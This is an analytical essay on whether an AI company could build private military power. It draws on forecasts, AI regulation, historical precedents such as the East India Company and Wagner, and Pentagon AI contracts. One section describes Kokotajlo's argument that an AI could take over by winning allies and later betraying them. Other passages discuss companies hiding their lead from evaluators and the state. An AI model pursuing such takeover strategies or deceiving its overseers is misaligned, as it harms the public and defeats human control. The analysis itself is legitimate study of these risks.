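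Amadori's argument is persuasive about motives but weaker about timing, because it assumes that states will understand what is at stake before the company finishes. If no government is paying attention, he expects another company or a manipulative executive to take over. His argument therefore allows for a private winner, but only if governments fail to pay attention for long enough.

In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would have some form of project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government might deal with AI companies as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and the leading companies might merge more or less voluntarily, so the project would not have to look like nationalisation. He expected officials to insist on a proper chain of command,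 on better protection from Chinese spies than any private firm could provide, and on control of what he thought would be the most powerful weapon in the world.

Aschenbrenner also wrote that if private companies developed superintelligence, individual chief executives could quite plausibly have the power to overthrow the government. But he expects the state to remove that danger in time.

He offers two precedents for how fast governments move. In the first days of March 2020, American officials were still dismissing Covid, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. The atomic bomb took much longer. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, a committee met, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money, and the full effort began only in December 1941. Judging by these examples, R could be anywhere from a few weeks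 to more than two years. A company's robot factories would look more like the bomb in 1939, when it was still a theory, than like Covid when hospitals were about to fill up.

By December 2026 the United States had no such project. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks the 2024 forecasts against events, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He points out that commercial deals and looser export controls run against the tighter security Aschenbrenner expected. In September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, all voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing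 ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, but a government about to take charge would not be loosening export controls and relying on voluntary oversight.

A government may not need to take control all at once. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a new Manhattan Project is unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion of private money and tens of thousands of participants. It predicts that control will tighten gradually as worries about national security grow. Every army depends on electricity and computers, but states mostly buy these from private firms and guard only the last steps toward a weapon, such as the design of a particular bomber. If AI follows the same pattern, the state could leave the models in private hands and still keep companies away from warheads and test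 ranges.

### Rival states

Foreign governments might act even if the American one didn't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, because they would otherwise be at its mercy. They might corrupt a training run through a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. The paper argues that the leading AI powers already deter each other in this way, because data centres are easy to attack.

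That argument is about states, but it also applies to a company. China would have no more reason to accept domination by an American chief executive than by an American president. A company would also be an easier target, since it has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But an attack on its data centres would be an attack on American soil, and China would have to consider how the US government might respond. A quieter option would be to tell the US government what the company was doing.

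Spies could also shorten W. Aschenbrenner thinks security at AI companies is so poor that China can steal their most important secrets. If he is right, Chinese intelligence might learn of a weapons programme before the FBI did.

It is less certain that rivals would strike. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States had the motive, the means and several years of warning, but still decided that an attack would be worse than living with a nuclear-armed China.

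### Outrunning the response

People who think a company might win anyway reply that it could grow too fast for anyone to stop. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a LessWrong post written after a public argument between the investor Gavin Baker and two Anthropic representatives, including Amodei, calls this "escape velocity". A company or country reaches it if its power becomes self-sustaining before the people it threatens can recognise the danger, organise and use their own power against it. This is close to the condition B < W + R, except that R now includes the time rivals need to agree with one another.

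The post's historical examples are Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan. Each won at first because it moved faster than its enemies could unite against it, and lost after its expansion slowed. Given enough time, even the United States and the Soviet Union fought on the same side. A transition to superintelligence that took ten years would therefore be much less likely than a sudden one to leave one company or country dominant.

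The post also describes early signs of resistance to Anthropic, including a price war started by Meta, a coalition of large AI companies around openly available models, and Anthropic's quarrels with the American government. Together, Anthropic's opponents are still stronger than it is, but perhaps not for much longer. One commenter adds that copies of the same AI might cooperate far better than people in a large organisation, which would remove one of the usual limits on a company's growth.

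The evidence in the post is nearly all about revenue. France, Germany and Japan already had armies when they started, but an AI company would have to create one. Suppose a company begins with a thousandth of its opponents' military capacity, and theirs doesn't grow. It needs ten doublings to match them (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If they take 18 months to notice and act, its capacity must double about every eight weeks to match theirs in time. Binder's model and Forethought's estimates both put the early doublings of automated industry at roughly a year each, so catching up would take around ten years. If a tenth of the opponents' capacity were enough, it would still take almost seven. A company could build enough weapons before its opponents acted only if the very fast growth that Davidson and Hadshar expect much later came at the beginning.

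Better weapons could make up for small numbers. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks that after a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be just as decisive. If so, a government could see everything the company was doing and still be unable to stop it. But the coalition had hundreds of thousands of trained troops and had spent decades building its equipment in quantity. The war shows what superior weapons can do once they are fielded, and fielding them is the step that would take a company longest.

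### What officials can learn about the models

Governments can estimate how dangerous a company is only if they know what its best model can do. Satellites can photograph factories, but they can't detect that a model has become the world's best weapons designer. If officials knew of such a model, they would have a reason to look more closely at factories whose purpose is unclear, which would shorten W.

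California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of any risk assessments of models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

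Neither law is aimed at private arsenals. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, crimes such as cyberattacks or murder that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. It doesn't cover a model designing attack drones for its owner. The law's whistleblower protection mainly covers employees who work on safety risks, so a purchasing manager who raised concerns about orders for drone motors would have to rely on other laws.

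Reporting duties also depend on companies deciding that the duties apply to them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses the similar duty in European law, which depends on how "serious incident" is defined. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software components, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. If companies can be unsure whether they have to report an accident, a company that was arming itself would have little trouble finding reasons not to report its plans.

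Amodei has asked for stricter rules several times in 2026. In June, he proposed that the government test powerful models as the aviation regulator tests planes. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. That list did not include conventional weapons. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator, on top of what California and New York require.

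In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress and for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included these evaluators in an outline for legislation. They would have employee-like access, and Anthropic has already begun working with some voluntarily. Amodei also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would slow the growth of a small lead into a large one.

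Evaluators inside a company would be a real improvement on published reports. They could test a model months before its release, ask what a large block of computing was for and talk to staff. But they would see little of a factory owned by a subsidiary, and the company would know whom it had to deceive. To catch the secret diversion of computing that Davidson fears, they would need access to the company's models and complete records of how the company itself uses them.

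Forethought proposes that once AI becomes powerful enough at developing weapons, private actors should not do this work without substantial government oversight, and small groups of officials should not do it without oversight from other parts of government. It also recommends that companies share information on what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and that governments hire enough technical experts to understand the information.

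Such a rule would make the design stage illegal, long before anyone ordered explosives, and would give investigators a reason to look at a company that so far owned only robots. It would be difficult to write because better batteries, navigation and resistance to radio interference improve both delivery drones and attack drones, and somebody would have to decide when that work becomes weapons development. Officials would also need to know that a model had become good enough for the rule to apply, and the company would usually know first.

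## What does history show about private groups that held armed force?

Private groups have held armed force before, some with a government's permission and some against its orders. None of the groups described here began with a better way of designing weapons, as an AI company would. The Manhattan Project did begin with new science, but a government ran it, so it mainly shows what the government supplied that a private group of physicists would have had to find elsewhere. These four cases are hand-picked and famous, so they can show how a group gains and loses armed force, but not how often such attempts succeed.

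| Case | Weapons and money | Legal right | Who supplied the rest | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company, 1600–1858 | Trade, then Bengal's taxes | Royal charters and a Mughal grant | Indian soldiers and bankers, the Royal Navy | Parliament tightened its control, then the Crown took over |
| Cortés and Pizarro, 1519–1548 | Private investors and the men themselves | None at first for Cortés, a royal contract for Pizarro | Local allies | The Crown sent its own governors |
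| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | The US government | Wartime powers | Industrial firms and about half a million workers | A state monopoly |
| Wagner Group, 2014–2023 | Mostly the Russian state | None, only official tolerance | The Russian army and prisons | A mutiny, then absorption by the state |

### A trading company with an army

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. Later charters let it make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, and a 1668 charter gave it Bombay for £10 a year. The company therefore had the legal right to use force, which AI companies lack, long before it had much military power. For decades its soldiers mostly guarded trading posts.

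The East India Company became a territorial power by winning a battle it had largely arranged beforehand. In June 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 men against Siraj ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal, who had perhaps 50,000. Clive had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's generals, and some of Bengal's richest bankers backed the plot. Mir Jafar kept his troops out of the fighting at Plassey, and the company made him ruler. The British state helped too. Royal Navy ships had carried Clive's force to Bengal, and a regular army regiment fought beside the company's men.

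In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, home to more than 20 million people. Clive expected a yearly surplus of about £1.65 million after paying for government and the army. The company spent the taxes on goods to export and on soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. Its armies grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to 115,000 in 1782 and 154,000 in 1805. By 1857 they had more than 250,000 men, at least four-fifths of them Indian.

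The East India Company is the closest precedent for Davidson's industrial giant, because it built up a large income first and a large army afterwards. But it took Bengal before steam engines and factories had added much to British power, so new technology mattered less than Davidson implied when he told 80,000 Hours that Britain built its empire largely on the Industrial Revolution. The company's advantages in 1757 were good muskets, quick-firing field guns and well-drilled infantry. Indian rulers copied all of these within a few decades, often with the help of French officers. Mysore, in southern India, also had better rockets than any European army. By 1799 the company's income mattered more than its lead in weapons, and it used Bengal's money and the help of Indian allies to defeat and kill Mysore's ruler, Tipu Sultan.

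The British government was slow to take control of the East India Company. A letter from Calcutta took about six months to reach London, so the directors often heard of a war when it was well under way. Ministers also had a reason to be patient, because the company paid the government £400,000 a year from 1767. Parliament got its chance in 1772, when the company had to ask for a loan after rising military costs and a famine that killed millions of people in Bengal in 1769 and 1770.

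Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773 and passed the Regulating Act. The Act created a governor-general for Bengal and a supreme court in Calcutta, and required the company's directors to show ministers their letters about political and military affairs. A second Act, in 1784, gave a government board control over the company's civil and military policy. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its trading in 1833, after which the company was in effect a contractor governing India for the Crown.

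In May 1857, Indian soldiers of the company's Bengal Army mutinied at Meerut, and most of that army's infantry regiments either joined them or had to give up their weapons. The company needed regular British troops to survive. In 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territories and armies to the Crown. The British state had begun regulating this private power 16 years after Plassey and took 101 years to end it. Throughout that time the company had been useful to Britain and had never threatened the government in London.

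### Small expeditions, large alliances

Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro are the usual examples of tiny forces that overthrew large states. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who says he is not a historian, uses them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) to argue that an AI could take over the world without overwhelming power. His essay is about an AI acting for itself, but the argument would apply equally to a company using one.

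Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. His expedition was illegal, and the governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The most important ally was the city of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Historians such as Matthew Restall therefore see the conquest as largely a war among the peoples of Mexico.

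Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, in the middle of an Inca civil war. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. For months he gave orders through the captive emperor, and later he ruled through puppet emperors. His expedition and Cortés's in Mexico were both privately funded. The men served for a share of the loot, and many brought their own weapons. Pizarro had held a contract from the Spanish Crown since 1529, but Cortés got royal approval only in 1522, after he had won and sent treasure to the king.

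Kokotajlo does not think better weapons are enough to explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did. He thinks the Spaniards were also better strategists and diplomats, because they had practised in earlier conquests. They knew whom to befriend and when they could get away with breaking a promise. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might do for an AI what experience did for the Spaniards. He imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the AI advisers end up in charge.

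If Kokotajlo is right, a company could win with far fewer resources than its government has. But his account also suggests that it could not win alone, since allies did most of the fighting. A company that followed Cortés's example would look for a general, a governor or a political party with a grievance, and offer help. It would work with these partners at least until it was strong enough to betray them, as the Spaniards later betrayed their allies.

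Critics told Kokotajlo that disease explained much of the Spaniards' success, and he added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos. He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories, and his overall view is unchanged in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. It is hard to accept that withdrawal for Peru, where an epidemic probably killed the previous emperor and so set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo's best evidence against the caveat is his third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without the help of plague or civil war. But Albuquerque is a weak precedent for a private group, because he was carrying out a royal plan with royal ships.

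Kokotajlo also denies that he picked only the winners, arguing that three great conquests came from the same small region within a few decades. But some expeditions failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them reached Mexico City eight years later. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513. A fair estimate of the odds would have to include these failures.

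The Spanish Crown did not let the conquerors keep their power for long. It suspended Cortés as governor in 1526 and sent a viceroy in 1535. Rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541. Three years later his brother Gonzalo rebelled against a new viceroy, killed him in battle and controlled Peru. The Crown then sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, with hardly any soldiers but the power to grant pardons. Gonzalo's fleet defected to Gasca first. When the two armies met in 1548, most of Gonzalo's men deserted, and he was beheaded.

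### What physicists needed besides physics

On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The Manhattan Project tested a bomb about two and a half years later, on 16 July 1945. Almost all the work in between was industrial production.

Fermi's reactor had produced 0.2 kilowatts. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official 1945 account, estimates that making one gram of plutonium a day would release 500 to 1,500 kilowatts, at least 2,500 times as much. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), a US Department of Energy history, puts the plutonium in the test bomb at about 13½ pounds, or six kilograms. A plant making one gram a day would have needed nearly 17 years to produce that amount. The designers also had to plan a factory for separating plutonium from tons of uranium, after experiments with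 half a milligram of plutonium.

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, puts the project's spending up to the end of 1945 at about $1.9 billion, or $30 billion in 2012 prices. About 80 per cent went on plants to make uranium and plutonium for bombs, and 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, told Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". German physicists were not hopelessly far behind in theory, but Wellerstein notes that Germany never began an industrial programme.

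The project needed people on the same scale. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) finds that employment reached 125,310 within 22 months. Counting everyone who joined and left, he estimates that about half a million people, roughly one American in 250, helped make the bombs. During construction at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about a fifth of the workers left every month and recruiters had to replace them.

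DuPont, a chemical company, designed, built and ran Hanford. It took the job reluctantly, after General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, told its president that Roosevelt personally considered the work vital. The contract covered all of DuPont's costs and paid a fee of one dollar. DuPont gave up any patent rights and asked the government for protection against losses. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the company was still sensitive about charges that it had profiteered from the First World War, and promised to leave the bomb business after the Second. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that a few years later it agreed to build the hydrogen bomb plant, again for a fee of one dollar.

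DuPont knew little nuclear physics and relied on the University of Chicago for it, but its engineers helped shape the reactor's design. The physicists' design had about 1,500 tubes for uranium, and DuPont insisted on room for about 500 more. When the first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944, it kept shutting down because the reaction was producing a form of xenon that absorbed neutrons. The extra tubes held enough uranium to overcome this.

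A very capable model might have predicted the xenon and shown Groves which kind of bomb to build. He paid for both uranium and plutonium because nobody knew which would work, and the three uranium enrichment plants cost more than half of the money spent. Perfect foresight could have saved most of that, but the United States would still have had to build Hanford.

A company as rich as Alphabet could pay for a project the size of the Manhattan Project, but it could not take land under war powers, as the government did at Hanford in early 1943. According to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, officials told about 1,500 residents that the government had acquired their land, and gave landowners 30 to 90 days to leave. The physicists never owned what their work had made possible. In 1946 Congress handed the project's plants and laboratories to a new Atomic Energy Commission, and atomic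 research stayed a government monopoly.

The comparison applies best to weapons that require a rare material or a process nobody has tried on a large scale. It applies less well to drones, because no drone factory would need half a million people.

### An army on the state's payroll

The Wagner Group was a Russian mercenary company that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. It was headed by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had made his money in catering. Private military companies are illegal in Russia, and for years the Russian government denied any link with Wagner. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Wagner Private Military Company (PMC)* says the government lent Wagner its authority for as long as the company did what the government wanted.

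President Vladimir Putin admitted on 27 June 2023, three days after Wagner's mutiny ended, that the Russian state funded the group, which he had previously denied. Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget* quotes him saying the state had paid Wagner 86.3 billion roubles (about $1 billion) in wages and bonuses in a year and had set aside another 110.2 billion for insurance. TASS's *Putin says Wagner group fully financed by Russian government* adds that Prigozhin's company Concord earned 80 billion roubles in a year feeding the army.

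Putin had a motive to exaggerate how much Russia paid Wagner, since he wanted to show that Prigozhin had lied about being independent. Lieber Institute's *Putin Admits to Funding the Wagner Group* (2023) points out that Wagner also had income from Prigozhin's businesses and from foreign governments. Mali reportedly paid it $10 million a month, about an eighth of what Putin said Russia spent on wages and bonuses. Without Russian money, Wagner could probably have kept a small force in Africa but not its army in Ukraine. It had also filled that army with convicts, whom it could recruit only because the state let it into the prisons.

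Ammunition was a bigger weakness than money, because Prigozhin was rich but only the state could supply artillery shells in the numbers he needed. In early May 2023, while his men were fighting for the city of Bakhmut, he raged in a video at the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, claiming that Wagner lacked 70 per cent of the ammunition it needed (Meduza, *They're dying so you can get fat in your offices*, 2023). He filmed himself in front of dozens of his dead fighters, then threatened that Wagner would leave Bakhmut on 10 May (DFRLab, *Russian War Report*, 2023). On 7 May he announced that the ministry had promised him all the ammunition he wanted (Russian Life, 2023).

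The threat worked because Russia needed Wagner to finish the battle. Once Bakhmut fell later that month, Prigozhin had much less to bargain with. Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, June 23-30, 2023* (2023) dates the start of Wagner's withdrawal from the city to 1 June. On 10 June the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Putin sided with the ministry. The Congressional Research Service's *Wagner Group Mutiny in Russia* (2023) mentions speculation that Prigozhin at first meant only to block this order.

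On 23 June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner Group, mutinied. His men occupied Rostov-on-Don, a city of more than a million people and the headquarters for much of the war in Ukraine, and sent a column towards Moscow. They shot down several aircraft, killing at least 13 servicemen, and met little resistance on the ground. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russia's large security forces seemed surprised by the speed of the mutiny. The domestic security service may have known of the plan and told Putin, who did not act. If so, a government can have plenty of warning and still respond late.

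The mutiny nevertheless collapsed within about a day. Between 8,000 and 25,000 Wagner men took part, more than the few battalions that have sometimes been enough for a coup, but no significant part of the army or the government joined them. Prigozhin accepted a deal and turned back about 200 kilometres from Moscow. Putin let the fighters choose between signing contracts with the Defence Ministry, going home and moving to Belarus. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August, two months after he began the mutiny, and the ministry took over most of Wagner's work in Africa.

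### Distance and obedience

The early conquerors were far enough from home to win before their governments could forbid it. An AI company would be as close to its government as Prigozhin was to his, and his mutiny had to succeed within days or fail.

Distance kept governments from learning promptly what the conquerors were doing. Ministers in London read letters from Calcutta that were six months old. If AI research moved fast enough, officials might fall as far behind events at a company. That is more plausible for work inside a data centre than for building up a store of drones and explosives.

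The East India Company, Cortés and Francisco Pizarro also fought mainly against foreign states, and their own governments shared in the profits. Gonzalo Pizarro and Prigozhin turned on the states that had given them their positions, and both lost when too few people would follow them. An AI company that tried to seize power at home would be repeating their attempts. To follow the successful cases more closely, it would act abroad, perhaps by arming a friendly foreign government or fighting for one, probably with its own government's approval.

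None of these groups could copy its workers or rely on them to stay and obey. The East India Company's sepoys mutinied, Gonzalo Pizarro's soldiers took the Crown's pardons, and workers at Hanford quit by the thousand. A company with obedient machines would avoid these problems, which is the strongest reason to think it could do what no private group has done. But obedient fighters still need ammunition. In May 2023, Prigozhin had thousands of men willing to fight, but he had to beg Russia's Defence Ministry for shells.

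## How do AI companies' models reach armed forces today?

AI companies have so far acted as suppliers to armed forces. They provide models, and the Pentagon provides intelligence, secure networks, weapons and the people who may lawfully fire them. The United States used this arrangement in a war with Iran in 2026.

The main contracts date from July 2025, when the Pentagon signed two-year agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (Bowden, 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*). OpenAI had banned military uses of its models until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban in 2025. The companies are very unlikely to have signed for the money, since $200 million would cover only about five days of the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic later agreed to pay SpaceX for computing.

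### What the contracts exchanged

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, which the news site obtained by suing the government. Each company agreed to build prototypes for uses such as combat, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. The AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks grew out of these prototypes. The Pentagon later added items to the contracts, but the government blacked out their descriptions, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company is helping to design weapons.

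Under the contracts, the companies and the Pentagon also exchange information. The companies may receive test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. They would struggle to get this information elsewhere, and it helps them check whether a model solves a problem that commanders have. In return, they provide their best models, advise on AI strategy and explain what they expect future models to do. Google agreed to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI. Staff from all four companies join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through an imaginary crisis.

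The companies must also forecast the risks of their upcoming models, so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise". Such forecasts could help a government notice early if one company was pulling far ahead. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products, and that their forecasts so far have included little evidence. A company could hide its lead by leaving it out of its forecasts.

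An amendment dated 27 February 2026, covering OpenAI's work on classified networks, lets the company place engineers with military units, including the combatant commands that run American wars. There they could learn things about military work that are not in any dataset. In a separate article, The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that the papers were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

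### From a model to an air strike

The best-documented military use of a frontier model is in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for finding and striking targets. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the software works.

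Maven gathers intelligence from many sources onto one map. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models scan live satellite and drone video and put yellow boxes around possible targets. People check these labels. A user can then pick a target, and the software compares nearby aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

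Large language models, the kind that AI companies sell, came to Maven later. They let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest what to do next. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and at the start of the war with Iran it was the only one in Maven:

| Part of the chain | Who provided it | What it did |
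|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | US government | Supplied video, radar, intercepted signals and documents |
| Computer-vision models | US government and contractors | Marked possible targets |
| Language model | Anthropic | Answered questions, found patterns, suggested actions |
| Secure cloud | Amazon, under a deal announced in November 2024 | Ran Claude on computers approved for secret data |
| Platform | Palantir | Put everything on one map and ranked the weapons |
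| Operators and commanders | Armed forces | Checked targets and ordered strikes |
| Aircraft, ships and missiles | Armed forces | Carried out the strikes |

The American air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the system helped American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Al-Monitor (2026) reported an outside estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, which is consistent with Stanley's figure. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance for that article.

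Claude probably deserves only part of the credit. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the work of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Palantir and Anthropic did not announce their partnership until November 2024, so Claude can explain little or none of that gain. An official quoted by CSIS credits computer vision with making targeting ten times faster and language models with a further fivefold gain. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that Maven and the way the military organised itself around it mattered more in Iran than Claude did.

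Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, makes the largest claim for AI in targeting. He says one person can now plan 1,000 strikes for a single day in four hours, a job that used to take 50 people two weeks. If the 50 people worked ordinary office hours, that is about a thousandth of the labour. Sankar sells the software, so the figure may be generous. But even if he is right, American forces struck only about ten times as many targets in a day as before. Each strike still used up a munition and needed an aircraft or ship to deliver it. Supplies also worry Stanley, who said at the conference Harper covered that the Pentagon is not yet good at connecting its logistics and procurement data, which it would need to do in a war lasting months.

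Sankar also denies that AI picks the targets, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Both accounts can be true if the software proposes targets and people approve them. But 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and nobody outside the military knows how carefully people checked each one.

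On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Officials told the New York Times that American investigators had concluded the United States was responsible. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in that strike, he said he did not know. At least in this case, the company that supplied the model could not see how the military was using it, let alone control that use.

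### Chatbots, headsets and drone swarms

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website with chatbots for its staff's unclassified work, in December 2025. The site began with Google's Gemini and had added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok by the end of August 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) includes accounts from officials who use it. One refuses to look at his team's work until they have run it through AI at least once. Another pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government computers. He blamed the site's limits, since he could not connect it to his inbox or other software, or build AI agents with it. The military had taught sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July 2026, so access evidently varies. Still, a military can buy an excellent model and get much less out of it than an ordinary subscriber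 does.

AI companies also work with Anduril, which makes weapons. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril to improve defences against drones, to which Anduril would contribute data on drone threats. In May 2025 Meta and Anduril said they would develop headsets that show soldiers information about the battlefield. In both cases the AI company provides software or consumer electronics, and Anduril provides its experience of making military equipment and its relationship with the Pentagon.

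AI companies differ in how directly they will work on weapons. The Decoder describes a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms that obey spoken commands. OpenAI takes part through a partner, Applied Intuition, and limits itself to functions such as voice control. It will not let its technology fly the drones, choose targets or work with the weapons. SpaceX and xAI, which have since merged, were reportedly working on the whole project.

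### Advising the customer

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, also helps the Pentagon decide what to buy. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare. Demarest (2026), in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*, names its leaders as Musk, Anduril's founder Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. Their report is due by 28 January 2027, with a public version and a classified annex. Stanciuc (2026), in *Project Meridian*, reports that they are to identify the weapons troops will need and propose ways to develop, test and field them. In a memo, Hegseth names AI, autonomy, robotics, directed energy and biotechnology as the fields most likely to change war.

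Two of the study's three leaders run companies that could sell the Pentagon what they recommend. They can shape what the armed forces ask for, and the Pentagon has told every service to be ready to share its research on future warfare with the study. That influence would be far more useful than a secret factory to a company that wanted its designs fielded. The leaders won't command troops or sign contracts, however, and Congress would still have to provide the money. Musk's place in the study probably owes more to SpaceX's rockets than to Grok. When Hegseth toured SpaceX's factory, his hosts told him that manufacturing at scale was critical to the nation's strength, according to a Department of War transcript.

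### Who gains when the models are interchangeable?

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 article, the economist David Teece explains why inventors often lose the profits from their inventions to others. He argues that who profits depends on how easily others can copy the invention and who owns the complementary assets, such as the factories, sales staff and repair workshops that the product needs. If copying is easy, the profits go to whoever already has those assets.

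His main example is the CAT scanner, which takes X-ray pictures of slices of the body. The British company EMI invented it and brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a great deal of training and servicing to use the complicated machine, which EMI could not provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had the staff for this work. They took the scanner apart, copied its essential features and improved on them. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead in the market. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and that year the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to sell itself to another firm.

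Teece wrote about profit, but a company seeking military power would also want a say in how the army uses its product. His reasoning seems to apply here too, because profit and influence both depend on how badly each side needs the other. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar quality, so Teece would expect the gains to go to the Pentagon and Palantir.

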